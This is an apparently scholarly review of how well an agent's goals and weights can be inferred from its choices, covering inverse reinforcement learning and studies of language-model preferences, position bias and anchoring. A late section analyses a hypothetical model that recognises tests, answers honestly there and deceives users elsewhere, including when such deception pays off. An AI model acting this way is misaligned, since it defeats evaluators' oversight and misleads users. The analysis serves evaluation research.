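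Error-free comparisons can contain less information than noisy ones. Suppose a tenant always ranks a punctual bus ride above walking, and walking above a late ride. Values of 4, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do values of 1.5, 1 and 0, but a bus that is punctual half the time is better than walking under the first set and worse under the second. If the tenant sometimes made mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes would show which values are right. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on unlimited data and on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of a preference.

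### When the ambiguity matters

If c could be anything, an observer can plan the tenant's walk home just as well, but can't tell what the tenant enjoys. Skalse and colleagues generalise this distinction by treating ambiguity as harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. By this test, a Boltzmann-rational policy contains enough information to rank every policy in the environment where the observer saw it. An optimal policy is enough to find the best policies there, but not to rank the rest, except in a few special cases.

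These guarantees fail when the environment changes. Suppose walking is worth 1 and the bus company improves its service so that 90 per cent of buses are punctual. The bus is now worth 3.6 to the tenant who likes punctual rides and 0.4 to the one who likes late ones. The two tenants behaved identically before, but now the first should take the bus and the second should walk.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when one amounts to the opposite of the other. They show that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can differ by as much as 1 in the new environment.

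The result allows rewards of any size, which matters when the change is small. Suppose the share of punctual buses rises from 50 to 51 per cent. A tenant who values a punctual ride at 202 and a late one at −198 used to get 2 from the bus on average, as did a tenant with those values reversed. Now the first gets 6 and the second gets −2. If the observer knows that every ride is worth between −10 and 10, the bus must still be worth between 1.84 and 2.16 on average, and taking it is still right. The result also requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out. Ruling out such rewards would often be unrealistic, because people do care how things turn out.

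Changing the discount factor can cause a similar problem. The progress signal d − 0.9d′ doesn't change the behaviour of a tenant with a γ of 0.9. If someone plans for the tenant with a γ of 0.95, the signal equals a harmless one, d − 0.95d′, plus 0.05 for every block still between the tenant and home. With c = 4, standing outside the office for ever is then worth 24 and walking straight home is worth 21.6, so the best plan is never to go home, even though the reward fitted every walk perfectly.

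### Agents that do not discount exponentially

Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, is the only form of discounting under which the passage of time alone never changes an agent's preferences. In their paper on other forms of discounting, Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, and then enjoy a benefit of 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks good. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

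A naive agent, like the walker who gave in to the donuts, buys the membership but then goes home. A sophisticated agent doesn't buy it, and a resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. The same reward therefore produces three different behaviours, and an observer who assumes the wrong type of agent will infer the wrong reward.

Knowing the agent's type isn't enough either. Suppose a second naive agent gets a reward of 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. It might like owning a gym card. Buying is again worth 1 at the start, and exercising is again worth −1 at the gym, so this agent behaves exactly like the original naive agent, even if both choose noisily. But an adviser who corrects for the inconsistency by using a constant γ of 0.9 should advise them differently. The original agent should exercise, because the whole plan is worth −1 − 14.4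 + 24.3 = 8.9, while the second should buy the card and go home.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost all environments in which every task ends after a limited number of steps. Unless the adviser discounts the next step by the same factor as the agent, every reward has an indistinguishable counterpart with different optimal policies.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

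The observer's model of the agent will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate work out which errors the standard models are robust to. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer only has β wrong, the inferred rewards are all off by the same factor, so the ranking of policies is still correct. Any other error could make the ranking wrong. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, it is enough that the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. The model of a perfectly optimal agent is not robust to any errors.

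That tolerance for a wrong β depends on the observer seeing the exact choice probabilities and being able to fit them. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, a planner that assumed near-optimal agents did very badly with noisy ones, so a wrong noise level can still lead to poor results in practice.

Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more dangerous. If the observer assumes a γ of 0.95 but the tenant's is 0.9, the observer will conclude that the weight on d − 0.95d′ has no effect on behaviour. A large negative weight would then seem to fit the walks as well as any other, but a tenant with that weight and a γ of 0.9 would keep away from home. This is a worst case. An observer who preferred small weights would avoid it, although nothing in the behaviour would justify that preference.

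Small errors in the observed choice probabilities can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. If an agent is almost indifferent between two actions, recording that it chooses one of them 49.9 per cent of the time instead of 50.1 reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models guarantees that a small error in the observed policy leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

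This seems to contradict Hong and Bhatia, who gave conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. But they measured the error in the reward by the numerical distance between reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close in this sense and make opposite actions optimal, or be far apart and make the same actions optimal, like the rewards with c = 0 and c = 100. They add that Hong and Bhatia assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists. The objections are convincing when the observer wants to use the reward to choose actions.

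### Predicting an agent in new conditions

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows how the environment works and tries to infer the agent's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who knows the goal but not what the agent believes about the world, and ask what this observer can predict about the agent's behaviour in other conditions. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the conditions where the observer has seen it act.

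The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of recovery. Blood pressure also affects recovery. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

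The system knows what happens to the 40 per cent, but the data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond to the drug. If none of them would recover, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent of all patients, and if all of them would, it works for 100 per cent. For treatment 0, the range is 20 to 80 per cent. Treatment 1 could therefore be anything from 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better. Systems with beliefs at either end of this range would have behaved identically in training, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

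Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are the best possible. They can be informative when the new conditions are already common in the data. If 90 per cent of patients had that blood pressure, and those who had it and recovered made up 80 per cent of all patients under treatment 1 and 20 per cent under treatment 0, the ranges would be 80 to 90 per cent and 20 to 30 per cent. The observer could then be certain the system would not choose treatment 0. If the system is told only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any choice.

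Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the system's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1, the advantage of treatment 1 could be as low as −0.55, and the advantage of treatment 0 could be as low as −0.88 instead of −0.8. The system might also have learned a goal that only resembles recovery. If patients who recover meet this goal at least 90 per cent of the time, the lower limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If no link between the two goals is known, both limits fall to −1, and the data don't help predict what the system will choose.

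Bellot and colleagues also ask what behaviour reveals about whether the system considers its decisions fair or harmful. For fairness, they compare a patient's expected outcome with what the system believes it would have been if the patient had belonged to another group. Behaviour never shows whether the two are equal, or even nearly equal. A decision harms a patient who would have recovered with the default treatment but does not recover with the chosen one. Their published bounds on harm appear to contain a mistake, since they put it at 1 when both treatments cure everyone. Replacing the chosen treatment's recovery rate with its failure rate corrects them. Under the corrected bounds, the system could believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 in the training conditions harms anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of patients.

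### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Most methods deal with ambiguity by picking one of the rewards that fit the behaviour and treating it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error across all the rewards that fit. They also criticise Skalse and colleagues' test of whether the ambiguity is harmless for being all or nothing. The data fail the test if two fitting rewards lead to even slightly different results, although the difference might not matter.

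In their example, Alice drives along a road with balls (which she values at 0.7), squares (0.1) and triangles (0.2) on it. An observer who doesn't know these values has to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The observer has one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Among the rewards that fit all six, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An observer who picked a fitting reward at one end of the range could be wrong by 1.64.

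The guarantee holds but is weak, since the six pieces of evidence don't even show which policy Alice prefers. Its main benefit is that the observer knows her preference is still unclear and can ask for more evidence before acting. The method also needs bounds on the rewards, here 0 and 1, because comparisons alone don't fix their scale.

### Misjudging an opponent

This kind of ambiguity can directly harm an agent that has to bargain with another. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives an example based on the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a Responder a share of a pot of money. If the Responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, even though accepting would get them more money.

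In Clifton's model, the Responder considers any offer below 0.4 of the pot unfair. If it accepts such an offer, resentment lowers its utility by F. If it rejects the offer, it can expect a future gain of I, because a reputation for toughness leads to better offers. The Responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if it is greater than F + I. This means a Responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 behaves exactly like one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. Both reject everything up to 0.2, so we can't tell them apart however many games we observe.

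Now the Proposer plays a single game that both players know will never be repeated. Reputation no longer matters, so the Responder accepts anything above F. Suppose the true F is 0.15, but the Proposer started out 90 per cent sure that it was 0.05, and the observed games have not changed this belief. Offering just over 0.05 has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and offering just over 0.15 guarantees 0.85. The Proposer makes the lower offer, the Responder rejects it, and both get nothing.

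Clifton admits tilting the example towards a bad outcome. The Proposer makes this mistake only if its initial confidence in the wrong model is above about 89.5 per cent. With even odds, it offers 0.15. The robust rule from the previous example would avoid the mistake at any level of confidence. Offering 0.15 can leave the Proposer at most 0.10 worse off than the best offer would, whereas offering 0.05 can leave it 0.85 worse off.

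Real opponents may be harder to read than this one. Each player may have to model what the other believes about them, so more explanations can fit the same behaviour. Some opponents also have a reason to hide their goals. A Responder who rejects low offers only to build a reputation gains by looking like someone who can't stand unfairness, and will avoid any behaviour that would reveal the real motive.

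## What has been recovered from the choices of language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, the logit, for every possible next token and then draws one with the softmax rule. When the model must choose between two options by answering "A" or "B", the difference between the two logits is the log-odds of choosing A over B at a temperature of 1. An observer would have to estimate a person's log-odds from many choices, but can compute them without sampling error from a single question to an open model, whose files anyone can download.

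### Risk and position in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios. The question gave only each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. Seven of the models were open, so Buchanan and Foster read their logits. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimated the log-odds from repeated answers. Their decision model is

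log-odds of choosing A = b + κ(Δμ − θ·ΔR)

Here Δμ is A's advantage in expected return, in percentage points. R is the squared return plus the squared standard deviation, and ΔR is the difference in R between A and B. The bias term b measures a preference for the first option, κ is the weight on return, and θ is risk aversion. The weight on R is −κθ, so θ is a ratio of two weights.

Suppose one portfolio returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, and another returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10. The riskier one returns 5 points more, but its R is 875 higher, so a model without a position bias prefers it if θ is below 5/875, or 0.0057. Qwen 3 8B, with a θ of 0.0031, would choose it 67 per cent of the time, and Ministral 3 8B, with a θ of 0.0114, would choose it 38 per cent.

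All twelve models had a positive θ, between about 0.003 and 0.011. For the open models, Buchanan and Foster also report the position bias.

| Model | κ | θ | b, selected pairs | b, random pairs | Size of b, identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.63 | 0.0033 | 1.38 | 1.60 | at least 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.0031 | 0.30 | −0.99 | at least 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 0.0045 | −0.57 | −0.72 | over 10 |
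| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.0114 | 0.38 | 0.36 | at least 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.0079 | 0.72 | 0.79 | at least 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.0091 | 0.17 | 0.12 | at least 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.0048 | 0.59 | 0.56 | at least 1.9 |

Buchanan and Foster's algorithm picked the selected pairs as the most informative about the weights. The random pairs come from the same grid of portfolios. The last column is derived from their index of how evenly a model splits its probability between two copies of the same portfolio. It gives a lower limit on the average size of the model's lean toward one copy or the other.

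If the bias were constant, the last three columns would agree apart from their signs. For Qwen 3 8B, they range from a slight lean towards the first option, through a clear lean towards the second, to a near-certain choice of one position. Sampling luck does not explain these differences, because the model's estimate stayed between −1.06 and −0.92 over ten random draws of pairs. That estimate is precise, but it is an average over one kind of pair. Assuming a single b for all pairs is therefore a poor assumption for most of these models.

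Risk aversion was much more stable. Moving from selected to random pairs changed θ by at most 12 per cent, while κ rose by 7 to 47 per cent. The ratio of the weights was therefore easier to recover than the bias. This was partly because Buchanan and Foster showed every pair in both orders, which cancels any lean that stays the same when the order is swapped, even if it varies from pair to pair.

But θ depends on the wording of the question. When Buchanan and Foster presented the portfolios in a compact table, the θ of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, and with a third wording it was 0.0058. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with both alternative wordings, so its place as the most risk-averse model depends on the original prompt. Because logits have no sampling error, the standard errors, none above 0.0004, reflect only how well the formula fits the answers to one version of the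 question, and not the variation between wordings.

Buchanan and Foster write that the models "indulge this position bias" only when the portfolios are identical, so that it has no economic consequence. Their appendix contradicts this. Position decided 14 per cent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 per cent when the fitted utilities were equal, though it never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. This pattern alone does not show that the bias varies, because a constant bias would also change a choice only when the difference in value was smaller than the bias.

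Which model is most biased also depends on the unit. On the selected pairs, Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest bias in log-odds, 0.17. But its κ is so small that this bias is equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points of return, the largest of the seven models. Qwen 3 14B's bias is eight times larger in log-odds but equivalent to about 2.2 points.

The same problem affects another of their tests, which adds a third portfolio that is plainly worse than the other two. Under the softmax rule with fixed values, this should not change the log-odds between the first two. On an index where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 and Gemma 4 scored 0.12. These scores correspond to typical log-odds shifts of about 0.16 for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma, equivalent to roughly 4 and 2 points of return. Llama looks more consistent mainly because its logits respond weakly to everything.

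To check their method, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow their formula with a known θ. Like most recovery tests, this is a best case, because the model was trained to fit the formula that the method assumes. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the standard errors, 0.000003 and 0.000017, are too small for that to be true of either. The errors in the estimates are still small, at 13 per cent and 1 per cent.

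All these estimates describe immediate, one-token answers. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the models reason first, the position bias of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63 and that of Qwen 3 8B went from 0.30 to −1.14.

### Position in comparisons of text

Position effects vary just as much when models judge writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five older models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of a product, scientific paper or film, and saw each pair in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, the share of items for which a model picked the same position both times ranged from 0.08 to 0.84, with a median of 0.40.

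Żatuchin's description of these items as decided by position is too strong if the choices contain any randomness. A model with no position bias that chose at random, with equal odds, would pick the same position twice for about half the items. But chance cannot explain the most lopsided runs. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first text 92 per cent of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 picked the first film summary only 11 per cent of the time in another. When GPT-3.5 repeated that comparison on the same day, it picked the first summary 49 per cent of the time.

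A position effect can also look like a preference about content, such as a model's dislike of its own writing. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63 per cent of the time, about 20 points less often than other models chose the same descriptions. Each pair was shown in both orders, and Llama picked the same position both times for 72 per cent of these items, compared with 26 per cent for the other models. Among the remaining items, it chose its own descriptions 83 per cent of the time, 2 points more often than the others did. Showing both orders stopped the position bias from favouring either description, but the bias still pulled Llama's overall share towards one half, as in Liu and colleagues' study of language-model judges.

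### Hidden anchors in group discussions

Some researchers have looked for a constant pull in how models change their minds. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, study groups of three agents, all running the same language model, that discuss a medical diagnosis. Each agent gives probabilities to the possible diseases, reads one neighbour's previous answer and explanation, and then revises its own. In their model, the probability x_i that agent i gives to a disease changes in each round by

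−α(x_i − x_j) − β_i(x_i − b_i)

The first term pulls the agent towards its neighbour's probability x_j. The second pulls it towards a private anchor b_i with strength β_i. The anchor is a probability and is different from the bias term. If the anchor is the agent's initial opinion, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

Suppose an agent's probability is 0.60 and its neighbour's is 0.50, and the agent gives the neighbour a weight of α = 0.2 and an anchor of 0.95 a weight of β = 0.3. The neighbour lowers the agent's probability by 0.02 and the anchor raises it by 0.105, so the agent moves to 0.685. The Friedkin–Johnsen model could not produce this result from initial opinions of 0.60 and 0.50, because it keeps every opinion between the lowest and highest initial ones. Pokharel and Dantu introduced the anchor because opinions in real discussions often went outside that range. In 77 per cent of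 the runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest initial probability.

The anchor b cannot be estimated directly. The second term expands to −βx + βb, so a linear regression yields α, β and the product βb. The observer must then divide βb by β to get b. In the example, βb is 0.285. If the regression estimates βb correctly but estimates β as 0.25, the anchor comes out at 1.14, which is not a probability. Pokharel and Dantu replace such results with the nearest valid set of probabilities.

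The product βb is hard to estimate if the agent's opinion barely moves. When the opinion stays near 0.60, an anchor of 0.95 with a strength of 0.3 gives about the same pull, 0.105, as an anchor of 0.775 with a strength of 0.6. A change in the weight β can then offset a change in the constant βb, just as a weight whose input hardly varies can offset a bias.

Pokharel and Dantu ran three models on ten cases drawn from a set of 42 diseases, repeating each case with three random seeds, for a total of 90 runs. Each discussion lasted five rounds after the initial answers. They estimated the parameters from two runs of a case and tested the fit by predicting the changes in the third. The table shows the R² of each fit, which is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average change.

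| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor model, runs used in the fit | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, runs used in the fit | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Anchor model, held-out runs | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, held-out runs | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The anchor model was clearly better for all three on the data used to fit it, but on held-out runs it was better on average only for Llama. The good in-sample fit therefore did not show that the anchor was real. With a separate constant for every agent and disease, the model has 130 parameters for the 630 changes in a single run, so it can fit chance variation in that run.

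The average β was between 0.34 and 0.36 for all three models, and Pokharel and Dantu conclude that all of them are anchored about equally strongly. The evidence for this is weak. The fit gave gpt-oss as high a β as Llama, although gpt-oss's anchors made predictions worse. Five rounds are also too few to estimate β without a large bias. If an agent's probabilities drifted at random, without any influence from an anchor or a neighbour, fitting one β and a constant for each disease to five changes would still give a β of about 0.5 on average.

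Llama's held-out result is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that Llama began with a hidden belief. The held-out run was always another discussion of the same case, so the result shows that Llama's discussions of a case tend to end in a similar place. Persuasion could produce the same pattern. If two doctors start out thinking a diagnosis is as likely as not, and each then becomes 60 per cent sure of it for independent reasons, both should be 69 per cent sure after comparing notes, without any anchor. Llama's agents all read the same symptoms, so their reasons are not independent, but they may treat a neighbour's agreement as fresh evidence. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchor from outputs and did not find it inside the network.

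### Weighing honesty against kindness

Anchors and position biases are simple constants. Recovering the weights a language model gives to competing aims is harder. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a decision model that Yoon and colleagues developed for polite speech in people. In one example, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model picks one of eight replies.

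In the decision model, a reply's value is a weighted sum of three parts. The informational part rewards replies that let the listener work out the true rating. The social part rewards replies that lead the listener to expect a high rating. The presentational part rewards replies that make the speaker appear to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness, set by another parameter, φ, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty.

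Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" is 80 per cent sure of one star and expects 1.2 on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" is 30 per cent sure of one star and expects 2.2. The informational part is the logarithm of the probability the listener gives to the true rating, so "terrible" scores 0.98 higher on information (ln(0.8/0.3)) and 1.0 lower on kindness (1.2 − 2.2). If we ignore the presentational part and set the sensitivity of choice to 5, a speaker with weights of 0.6 on information and 0.4 on kindness chooses "terrible" over "not amazing" 72 per cent of the time. With the weights reversed, the speaker chooses "terrible" 26 per cent of the time.

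These weights would have no fixed scale if the observer also had to infer the three parts. Murthy and colleagues avoid this by asking each model separately whether a speaker who gave the cake, for instance, one star thought it was "not amazing". The answers give the literal meaning of each reply, from which the decision model calculates the three parts.

The fitted values responded sensibly to instructions. Telling a model to be informative raised its informational weight and φ, while telling it to make the listener feel good lowered both. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all shifted more than people do when given the same aims. Without such instructions, a small reasoning budget raised φ by about 0.23, which suggests the models gave higher priority to looking honest. Murthy and colleagues also tracked two small open models during training, across eight combinations of base model,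 feedback data and training method. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the differences between the base models persisted.

This is good evidence that the method detects a change in priorities, but weaker evidence that it attributes the change to the right weight. When the instruction was to make someone feel good, the presentational weight was mainly what rose, not the social one. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sycophancy, a concern with seeming kind rather than being kind. But kind replies usually also make the speaker look kind, so the two weights tend to favour the same replies, and how much of the change the method attributes to each depends on its exact formula.

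Their check on held-out answers does not settle this. The fitted parameters predicted choice frequencies better than randomly drawn ones, with a mean squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06, but other weights, either close to the fitted ones or quite far from them, might predict equally well. Murthy and colleagues caution that a model this complex may not allow robust inferences about its main parameters, and that these three aims may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

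### Rebuilding a reward that is already known

Nobody can check the fitted weights in the cake task directly, because the true weights are unknown. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used a known reward. They trained small language models to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to reconstruct that reward by inverse reinforcement learning. Their data were 20,000 pairs of outputs, one from the original model and one from the retrained model, and they assumed that the retrained model's output was always better.

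Many rewards fit such pairs. To narrow them down, Patel and colleagues gave extra importance to "failures", the pairs that the current estimate of the reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They report two measures of success, F1 and STARC. F1 measures how well the reconstructed reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, and higher is better. STARC measures the distance between the reconstructed and true rewards after removing differences in scale and starting point. The version used here runs from 0 for identical rewards to 2 for opposite ones.

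| Method (maximum-entropy versions) | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified from true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures identified from the reward's own uncertainty | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was farther from the true reward than the standard method. If the scores followed a normal distribution, its distance of 0.822 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.66 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 for the standard method. The lowest distance came from a version that already had the true labels for the failures, which an observer trying to discover an unknown goal would not have. Patel and colleagues incorrectly state that the version relying on its own uncertainty had the lowest distance.

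The difference between the two measures makes sense, because a classifier only has to separate toxic texts from non-toxic ones, while a reward also has to measure how much worse one toxic text is than another. The reconstructed rewards were still useful for retraining. Retraining a model with a failure-aware reward cut its rate of toxic output to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a standard reconstruction and 4 per cent for the true reward.

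Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter requirements on the failures shrink the set of rewards that fit, and infer that the estimates cannot move farther from the truth. This does not follow, because the retrained model will occasionally produce the more toxic output of a pair. The true reward favours the other output, so a strict requirement to prefer the retrained model's output excludes the true reward.

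### Preferences that did not work as incentives

The preferences a model shows in one kind of task may not affect what it does in another, even if an observer recovers them accurately. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and fitted a utility to each outcome. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome.

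The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote two versions of each piece, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two versions in both orders without knowing which outcome each was written for.

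If the preferences worked as incentives, the preferred outcome should have led to better writing. Writing done for that outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman found that the models do not always write as well as they can and that the judges can detect differences in quality, which rules out the two obvious explanations for a null result. When the prompt urged the model to make a strong effort, the piece won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. When the prompt called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled", the figure was 61.2 per cent. The models also responded to the sponsor's promise, since pieces that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against pieces with no cause attached.

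Several explanations remain. The stated preferences may not motivate the model at all. The model may treat the sponsor as fictional, or it may follow a rule that the quality of its work should not depend on who benefits, except for causes it was trained to avoid. An observer can't use the win rates to distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a model with a rule of impartial effort might still act on its preferences when it has to choose whom to help.

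Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are not evidence of incentive value or of effects on behaviour in other contexts. The first claim follows from their results for the tasks they tested. The second goes further than the evidence, since they also describe work by Slama and colleagues in which a model's preferences predicted its advice about donations and what it refused to do. The utilities seem to describe how a model evaluates outcomes when it has to compare them, a task more like giving advice than writing a translation.

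### When a model can recognise a test

The observer's data in all these studies come from situations that a capable model might recognise as tests. If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, its choices in tests need not reveal how it behaves elsewhere. In the running model, let t be 1 in a test and 0 in ordinary use, and write the log-odds, with T = 1, as

b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + (1 − t)(v1·x1 + v2·x2)

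The last part is zero in every test, whatever v1 and v2 are. Test choices therefore contain no Fisher information about v1 and v2, and thousands more tests would only make the estimates of b, w1 and w2 more precise. But the weights in ordinary use are w1 + v1 and w2 + v2.

A difference in objectives could produce such a pattern. Suppose one model aims to give accurate advice, and another aims to sell as much of a certain product as possible. The second expects its developers to withdraw it if they discover its aim. It values a dishonest recommendation at 1 and withdrawal at −100, and a dishonest answer in a test has a 50% chance of revealing its aim. Dishonesty in a test therefore brings an expected loss of 50 and a gain of at most 1, so the second model answers honestly, as the first does. Its position resembles that of the Responder who rejects low offers only to build a reputation.

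To mislead its testers deliberately, a model must recognise tests and know which answers the testers want. It must also have a goal that extends beyond the current conversation and expect the results to affect whether it can pursue that goal, since otherwise it has no reason to mislead them. Even without such a plan, training could have produced one habit for questions that look like exam questions and another for everything else. Test results would then be just as uninformative about the second habit.

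The second model is unlikely to recognise every test, so the observer has some chance of catching it. If it mistakes 1 per cent of tests for ordinary use, and is dishonest whenever it does, 300 independent tests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dishonest answer. But a careful model would be dishonest only when it was confident that it was not being tested. With the numbers above, dishonesty is worth the risk only if the model puts the probability of a test below about 2 per cent, so a test has to be very convincing to expose it. The same caution would make the model answer honestly in ordinary use whenever it even slightly suspected a test.

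Like Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this argument shows what behaviour cannot rule out, not that any particular model has a hidden objective or that such objectives are likely. It applies to logits as much as to sampled answers, because a model that adjusts its answers in tests does so by adjusting its logits. The argument matters more when a model could gain more by concealment. A model could probably gain very little by hiding which of two portfolios it prefers, but much more by hiding a willingness to deceive its developers.

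## Which observations would pin the weights down?

If a model recognises every test, an observer learns nothing about its weights in ordinary use by running more tests. In milder cases, more choices of a familiar kind refine the estimates that were already precise but barely improve the others. The observer can often learn more by changing the agent's situation or recording something besides its choices. Which change helps depends on why the weights are unclear.

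### Pairs that force a trade-off

The weights are hard to estimate in the town where closer flats are also cheaper, because either advantage could explain a choice. D-optimal design deals with this by choosing the questions that maximise the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. With two weights, the plausible values fill an ellipse whose area is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so maximising the determinant makes the ellipse as small as possible.

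Suppose the observer asks n questions, half about a pair of flats with differences (x1, x2) and half about a pair with differences (y1, y2). If the agent picks flat A with probability P in the first pair and Q in the second, the determinant is

(n/2)² · P(1 − P) · Q(1 − Q) · (x1·y2 − x2·y1)²

The middle factors are large when neither choice is predictable. The last factor is zero when one pair is a scaled version of the other.

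An agent has the weights of the running example (w1 = 1, w2 = 0.5), no bias and T = 1. The observer has already seen it make 200 choices between two flats, A and B, where A is ten minutes closer and 100 euros cheaper. The observer can observe 200 more choices.

| Flat A in the new pair | Agent picks A | Determinant | Error of w1 | Error of w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes closer, €100 cheaper (same pair) | 82% | 0 | – | – |
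| 20 minutes closer, €100 cheaper | 92% | 420 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 10 minutes closer, €100 dearer | 62% | 5,600 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 minutes closer, €200 dearer | 50% | 13,400 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

For the same number of choices, adding a pair in which closeness and rent conflict leaves errors less than half as large as adding a second aligned pair does. The last row is the best by D-optimality because the determinant measures joint precision, even though the error for w1 is slightly larger than in the row above. An observer who cares only about w1 should use another criterion.

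Conflicting pairs help so much here because the existing data lack them. But if the observer had used only the last two pairs, with no aligned choices, the error of w1 would be 0.32 again, because those two pairs involve nearly the same trade-off.

The best pair also depends on the weights, which the observer doesn't know. In practice the observer starts from a guess, asks some questions, re-estimates the weights and uses the new estimate to pick the next pair. A third kind of pair is worth including even if the formula doesn't call for one, because two weights can fit any two choice frequencies exactly. With only two kinds of pair, the observer could never find out that the agent doesn't add up weighted attributes.

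### Changing one influence at a time

Sometimes the unknown is the weight an agent gives to another person's example. *Aspiration-Weighted Influence* (Ye, 2026) models a follower who watches an influencer choose from a wider range of options than the follower can afford.

Suppose a tenant can afford only flats A and B and follows an influencer who also features a penthouse. Each time the tenant considers a flat, the idea comes from the influencer with probability α and from the tenant's own taste otherwise. If the penthouse comes up, the tenant tries again. Let p0(x) be the probability that the tenant's own taste would produce flat x, q(x) the share of the influencer's attention that goes to x, and s the share that goes to flats the tenant can afford. The tenant then picks x with probability

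P(x) = ((1 − α)·p0(x) + α·q(x)) / (1 − α(1 − s))

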